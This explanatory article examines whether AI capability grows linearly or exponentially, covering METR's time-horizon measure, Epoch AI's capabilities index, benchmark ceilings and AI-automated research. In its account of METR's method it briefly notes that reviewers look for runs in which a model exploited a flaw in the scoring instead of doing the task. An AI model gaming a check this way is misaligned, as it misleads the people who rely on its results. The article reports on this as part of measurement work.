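# Is progress in AI and robotics linear or exponential, and could parallel research make it accelerate?

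## What would it mean for AI progress to be linear or exponential?

Artificial intelligence (AI) progresses when newer systems do work that older ones could not, or do the same work better and more cheaply. Several research institutes now track this progress with numerical measures, some of which rise by about the same amount every year while others double every few months. Forecasts depend heavily on which curve a forecaster extends, because a straight line and a doubling curve that are close together for a year can be far apart after five.

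In mathematics, "exponential" describes the pattern of growth, not its speed, though in everyday speech it often means little more than "very fast". A savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. A fast train travelling at constant speed covers distance linearly.

### The shapes of growth

Growth is linear if a quantity rises by the same amount in each period. The formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b is the yearly gain and t is the time in years. Growth is exponential if the quantity rises by the same percentage in each period, so it always takes the same time to double. The formula is then y = a × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.

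If AI progress were linear, an index of AI capability might start at 150 and gain 14 points a year. If it were exponential, the length of the longest task an AI system can manage might start at 1 hour and double every four months. The 14-point rate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, which found that the best score on its capability index has risen in a straight line at that rate since September 2024. The four-month doubling time is a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy, since three doublings a year multiply the task length by eight.

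| Years elapsed | Index, +14 a year | Task length, doubling every four months | Doublings so far | Task length with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 164 | 8 hours | 3 | 7.9 hours |
| 2 | 178 | 64 hours | 6 | 60 hours |
| 3 | 192 | 512 hours | 9 | 339 hours |

The index adds 14 points in both the first year and the third. The task length adds 7 hours in the first year and 448 in the third, although its doubling time has not changed. Much of the confusion about whether AI is "accelerating" arises because an exponential curve seems to speed up when measured in hours but seems steady when measured in doublings.

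In superexponential growth, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling of the task length takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. After one year there would be three completed doublings, the same as with a constant four-month doubling time, but after three years there would be 21 instead of nine. The doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...) add up to 40 months, so the curve would pass every limit within that time. Mathematicians call curves that reach infinity at a fixed date hyperbolic, and no real quantity can follow one to the end. Some superexponential curves never reach infinity. If the doubling time halves every ten years, for example, growth keeps getting faster but the quantity is finite at every date.

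A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point where it grows fastest, and then levels off towards a ceiling. The last column of the table follows the best-known sigmoid, the logistic curve, with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. After two years it has reached 60 hours and the exponential 64, a gap that the noise in most real measurements would hide. The inflection point comes four months into the fourth year, at 500 hours. An observer with only the first two years of data can therefore hardly tell the two curves apart, let alone estimate the ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI task length, gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve, explaining that small differences in data from only the left side of the S can shift the estimated ceiling enormously.

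It is also hard to tell a line from an exponential over a short stretch of data. If the task length starts at 60 minutes and doubles every four months, it grows to about 71, 85, 101 and 120 minutes over the first four months. The monthly gains increase, but anyone who looked at only two of those months would reasonably draw a straight line through them.

### What a logarithmic axis does

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 100 hours is as long as the step from 100 to 200. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 8 is as long as the step from 8 to 64. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis because taking the base-2 logarithm of the exponential formula gives log₂ y = log₂ a + t/T, which is linear in t. For the task length in the table, the line starts at zero and rises by three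 units a year, one for each doubling.

The other shapes change as well. Superexponential growth still curves upwards on a logarithmic axis, and a sigmoid flattens out on it. Linear growth bends downwards, because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. For the index the bend is slight: 14 points are 9.3 per cent of 150 and 7.9 per cent of 178. (Percentages of an index with an arbitrary zero point mean rather little in any case.)

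A logarithmic axis is therefore a convenient test for exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) used one to plot the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would have produced a straight line, but his plot curved upward. By his reckoning, speed for the same money doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Growth whose doubling time shrinks like this is superexponential, and Kurzweil called it "double" exponential.

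Two analysts may describe the same data as linear and exponential without disagreeing, because the label also depends on the scale of the axis. Before comparing growth curves, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of METR's task lengths, since this puts them on a roughly linear scale. A "linear" trend in that analysis is therefore exponential in hours, and an "exponential" trend would be double exponential in hours.

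### Inputs, capability and impact

"AI progress" can refer to at least three things. Inputs are the money, chips, electricity and research labour that developers use. Capability is what the resulting systems can do. Impact is the effect of those systems outside the laboratory, such as revenue or economic output. A claim that progress is linear or exponential has no definite meaning until one knows which of the three it concerns.

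Inputs to AI have grown exponentially. Josh You estimated in a November 2026 data insight, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that Anthropic's spending on computing power was rising fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that sustaining recent growth in computing power requires exponentially increasing capital, and the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

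Counting chips alone understates developers' resources, because algorithms improve too. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer runs four times as many chips, and its researchers find a method that gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute rises twelvefold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks gains in algorithmic efficiency, which specialists often call algorithmic progress. Effective compute is partway between a measure of inputs and a measure of capability, since better algorithms are themselves a product of research.

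Capability is harder to measure than money. Developers usually test it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a system scores between 0 and 100 per cent, and such a score cannot grow exponentially for long. The newsletter post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* shows this for GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI output with that of human experts. An exponential curve through the scores stood at 87 per cent on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have crossed 100 per cent around 21 April. The post is right that the true curve cannot be exponential, but it does not follow, as the post concludes, that AI itself is improving along a sigmoid. Every percentage score must level off near 100, even if systems keep improving at things the test doesn't measure.

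Two measures avoid the fixed ceiling. The first is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time, and finds the task time at which that chance is one half. The time horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. On tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person.

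The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the source of the 14-points-a-year figure. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and success on harder benchmarks counts for more. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

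The two measures agree closely on which models are better and by how much, but they produce curves of different shapes. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which uses the same method with extra internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* compared those scores with the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon and found a straight-line relation with an R² (the share of the variation the line explains) above 0.99. So when the index rises at a steady rate, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The same models can therefore produce a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other, which leaves open whether either scale is the more natural one.

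Impact, measured here by revenue, has followed a third pattern. In data up to early 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 10 times a year and OpenAI's 3.4 times a year since each company passed $1 billion. From July 2025, Anthropic's rate was lower, at 7 times a year. That is still extremely fast, but exponential growth means a constant percentage rate, and Anthropic's was falling. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability. Almost any new product that sells well has rapid percentage growth at first, and a company can win customers for years with a product that hardly improves.

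These shapes can all occur together without any special mechanism. Suppose that computing power doubles twice a year and that each doubling adds 7 points to a capability index. The index then rises in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Suppose also that customers spend twice as much for every 5 points of improvement. A 14-point gain then produces 2.8 doublings of revenue, or nearly a sevenfold increase each year. Inputs and impact grow exponentially while capability, on this index, grows linearly. Both rules are invented, and real spending surely depends on much besides a test score, but the example shows why evidence about how one of the three grows cannot establish how another does.

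### Where the dispute comes from

The argument predates current AI systems and began with computer chips. In the mid-1970s, Gordon Moore, one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, noted that manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months, a pattern that became known as Moore's law. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, saw it as one instance of a much broader pattern. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that the more capable methods from one stage of technology are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into advancing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

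Kurzweil argued that each technique delivers exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a new one takes over. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. So a chain of sigmoids can add up to a long exponential, provided that a successor always arrives in time.

Kurzweil used this to forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His forecast assumes that the pace doubles every decade, whereas most people, he thought, extrapolate the present pace, which he called the "intuitive linear" view. The figure credits each decade with the pace it reaches at its end. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is a little under 15,000 years, which hardly weakens the claim. A more serious problem is that a "year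 of progress" in technology as a whole has no measure comparable to the price of computation, which is the subject of Kurzweil's best data and is an input to AI. He relies on his theory of how technology evolves to get from that price to progress in technology as a whole.

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet used the same growth in resources to argue against Kurzweil. The number of scientists had risen roughly tenfold in fifty years and computers had become vastly faster, Chollet wrote, yet physicists did not understand physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. He argued that exponentially growing effort has produced only steady progress because important discoveries become harder to make. His evidence for steady progress was a general impression of several fields, so he, like Kurzweil, had no unit for measuring it.

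The dispute has since become practical, because AI companies increasingly use AI systems in their own research. A company can run as many copies of an artificial researcher as its chips allow, without waiting years to train each one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, if AI systems took over AI research, the resulting feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery and speed progress up considerably. But some research steps must wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers are available. Epoch AI published a report in July 2026 on how these limits could delay a technological singularity, meaning runaway technological growth, even after research and development are automated. The questions are therefore what shape progress in AI and robotics has now, and whether many researchers working in parallel,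 human or artificial, could change it.

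## What do the main measures of AI capability show?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index now go back far enough to show a growth rate and, more tentatively, changes in that rate. METR and Epoch both revised their methods in 2026, so published growth figures come from different versions of the measures and do not always agree.

### From task times to a time horizon

Most of the horizons published in 2026 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a test suite METR (2026) released in January. It contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

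METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.

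Next, METR runs each model on each task several times. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and returns the result of each action. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

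Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. Each model has two fitted parameters, h and β. The parameter h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because when t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less, so that no one family dominates the result.

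For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β works out at roughly 0.6. On the curve, the model has an 82 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 80 per cent time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is about a tenth of h.

METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, at 2 hours 17 minutes. That chance is an average over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

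### The time horizon has grown faster since 2023

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Less than three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, roughly a 200-fold increase.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
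| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the last entry is only a lower bound.

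The original 2025 measurements gave a doubling time of about seven months over the period from 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 left this long-run figure unchanged, but it shortened the doubling times for recent years:

| Models from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
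| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

All these rates can be correct, because they cover overlapping periods in the same data series. But if the recent figures are right, the time horizon has either grown exponentially and then switched to a faster exponential, or grown superexponentially throughout. METR tested linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either, but that test predates most of the fast growth.

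Part of the recent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It gave the 131-day figure a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days but gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which is the least reliable of the three because it covers the shortest period.

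Other readings fall between the two. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once a sizeable share of spending on computing power goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. The figure most often quoted in late 2026 is a doubling every four months.

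Forecasters who relied on the older trend were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, compared with slightly less than 20 hours on the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 was released three weeks later, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 took 73 days, but would have taken about 230 at the seven-month rate. However, the intervals for the two models overlap widely, and Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

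### The correction of March 2026

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. It had penalised large values of β through regularisation, a common statistical method for keeping a fit away from extreme values. This made every curve slightly too flat.

This tended to lower the 50 per cent horizon of a weak model and raise that of a strong one. The suite has few tasks long enough for a strong model to fail, so the estimate of its horizon relies largely on extending the curve from shorter tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. The table's entries up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

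The correction matters little for the trend. With a doubling time of four months, a 20 per cent cut equals about 39 days of progress. But it prompted METR to examine its other modelling choices, some of which mattered more.

### Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has actual human times for just five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. When a model can do most of the suite, there is therefore very little data for estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time.

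The logistic fit can produce odd results, as it does for Claude Opus 4.6. Like other models, it occasionally fails tasks that ought to be trivial, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve give 50 per cent horizons for this model that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and most are lower than the published one.

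A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15 per cent of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks in which the model has to optimise code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the scores are probably genuine.

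Figures for how long tasks take humans are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, although METR stresses that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

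Most of these problems have little effect on the growth rate. If METR had overestimated every task length by half, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) re-analysed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

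However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of METR's original authors, noted that most of the longest tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating their length could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

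Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) instead estimated the relation from data on 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in their horizons during that period may result from how the scale is built rather than from faster gains in ability.

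### How well the tasks represent real work

METR's tasks are better defined than the work in most jobs. Each is self-contained, has a precise goal and comes with a program that can check the answer. METR times people who are new to the task, so they often take longer than someone who already knows the code. A two-hour task in the suite is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee.

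In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warned against reading too much into the horizons. The same method gives fairly similar values for mathematics, but values 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models' vision is poor. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, so the pattern of growth may apply more widely than the horizon lengths themselves. According to the note, some work is worth handing over to a model only if the success rate is 98 per cent or more. Measuring horizons at 99 per cent would take around 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than the entire suite contains.

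Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI systems succeed much less often at real work than on the suite. OpenAI's staff recorded how often coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work on their own, completed real research tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 per cent. By contrast, METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model already available in March, predicts a success rate of about 70 per cent on a three-hour task.

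Fitting a METR-style curve through OpenAI's two points for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from a little under one hour to a little over two, doubling in about five months. With only two points per curve, this calculation is very rough, but it suggests that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's and may still be growing at a broadly similar rate. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. The dispute is partly about which success rate matters, and four to seven months of data from one company cannot settle it.

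In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential improvement on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why progress on such tasks has been faster.

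### How Epoch AI estimates its capabilities index

The ECI needs no human times. It relies on a standard method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the same logistic function that METR uses, θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

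Suppose a equals 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 73 per cent on the easier benchmark and 27 per cent on the harder one. Its ability is therefore one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the two benchmarks are two units apart. Epoch AI can then compare a weak model tested only on the easier benchmark with a strong model tested only on the harder one. In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI then converts these units into index points.

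METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, which helps explain why the index and the logarithm of the time horizon rise together. But METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' results. The index therefore has no unit as easy to interpret as an hour of work. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of slightly less than a year's progress at the recent rate.

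The index is also more precise than the time horizon for frontier models. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three months of progress in either direction. The interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

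Epoch AI first reported a speed-up in the index around the end of 2025. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, while its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* noted that METR's time horizon accelerated less, by 40 per cent, in October 2024. The scores from before 2023 were very uncertain, and a search for a change of slope in noisy data will often find one by chance.

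In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore ran a stricter test on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A third combined several mathematics benchmarks into one index, using the same kind of model as the ECI. The last was an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t the time in years:

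| Curve | Form | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | It differs between reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | It changes once at most, at a date the fit chooses |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but ever more slowly |
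| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

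A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the scores up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with the later scores. It then added the next model's score, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff, which was long enough to count as forecasting and short enough for the few years of data available.

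Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset. One included only models that set a record on release, and another included only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score so far on each day, one with steps at each release and the other with straight lines between releases. Epoch AI also left out individual models or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

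Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The results held in all four versions of the data. But on any single measure, several of the curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

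Two separate lines describe a single change of speed, with steady progress before and after. After the change, the ECI grows linearly at a new rate, and the time horizon grows exponentially with a shorter doubling time. The quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves all imply that progress will keep speeding up. This is the most important distinction for a forecast of the next five years, but the study does not show which description is right. The split also explains the change only in hindsight. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before September 2024, and the method cannot predict the next change of this kind.

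WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have put in the most effort. The acceleration may be weaker in other areas, and it could be partly an artefact of the scales.

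### The index since reasoning models

Epoch AI updated the result with data up to 1 September 2026. The 14 points a year is the rate for reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimated a rate of only 6 for other models. The initial jump was about 4.7 points, measured as the gap between the two trend lines in mid-September 2024. That equals nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The new line had shown no sign of bending upwards by then. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the trend in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above it in June, but o1 had been as far above it as GPT-5.5 Pro in December 2024. No model in the dataset from the two months after Claude Fable 5 beat its score, so by mid-August the record was two points below the trend.

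Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. The trend from September predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent interval reaching almost exactly to 174. Since Claude Fable 5, the record had risen at 27 points a year, nearly twice the usual rate. However, growth can easily appear this fast over short periods between records. Between September and December 2024 the record rose from 136.6 to 142.7, a rate of 23 points a year, and growth then settled at around 14 points a year. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a Bayesian model to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the November score may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

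The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the scores of the company's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included several unreleased models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledged that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. In his view, the internal models rule that reading out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

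A company can also improve faster than the field by catching up with it. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5 held the record the following June. Catching up accounts for about a fifth of the 15.5-point gain between the two Anthropic models. The rest amounts to about 18 points a year, which is somewhat above the trend for the frontier, though measured over little more than eight months.

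## Does the answer depend on the scale?

METR's time horizon doubles every few months and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, yet the two agree closely on how models compare. Whether progress is linear or exponential must therefore depend at least partly on the scale. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that no existing scale can settle the question. Lewis describes the two charts as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and he thinks neither axis measures capability itself.

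### Interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as hours, dollars and kelvins do, so "twice as much" makes sense.

Suppose water warms from 10 °C to 20 °C in one hour and to 40 °C in the next. The Celsius reading doubles every hour, but the Fahrenheit readings of 50, 68 and 104 do not, because Fahrenheit puts zero at a different temperature. On both scales, though, the second gain is twice the first. An interval scale is therefore enough to tell whether growth is linear or speeding up, but a claim of constant doubling time also requires a true zero. An ordinal scale supports neither claim, because it fixes only the order of the values, so we can stretch the axis to make any rising curve a straight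 line.

A test measures capability on an interval scale only if its scores match the skill tested very closely and that skill very closely matches what people care about. Sprint times come close, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But a pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, though not 50 per cent better. A looser match is good enough for ranking models but not for measuring the distance between them.

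The value of an extra percentage point can also vary along the scale. An autopilot that gives correct commands 99 per cent of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a per cent. But an AI that succeeded in even 1 per cent of its attempts at major scientific discoveries would be momentous, and later gains might matter less.

### Floors and ceilings

Scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, have gone from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. When Epoch AI launched this part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

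Near the bottom of the scale, the test can hardly distinguish models with little ability from models with none, which is called the floor effect. A model with a 1-in-200 chance on each of the 43 problems would score zero about four times in five, while a model with no chance would always score zero. At the top, a model that solves everything cannot improve its score, however much better it becomes. A chart of Tier 4 scores would therefore start flat, rise and flatten again even if mathematical ability had grown steadily or exponentially throughout. The ceiling may also be lower than 100 per cent if some problems are faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

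Scores in the middle of the range are also hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* considers a sudden 20-point gain on the original 300 FrontierMath problems, or 60 extra solutions. The model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one technique that solved 60 similar problems. Models also don't master the difficulty levels in order. According to the post, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to differ in roughly this way: one solved about 40 per cent of the easier tiers and 20 per cent of Tier 4, while the other solved about 60 per cent and 5 per cent. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight Tier 4 gets.

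### Elo ratings and the capabilities index

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have no maximum score. The chance that player A beats player B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are their ratings. A 100-point lead gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Raising 10 to the power S/400 converts a rating into what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry strength. This has a true zero, and doubling it doubles a player's odds against every opponent. So a player who gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, by 78 per cent a year. Both descriptions are correct.

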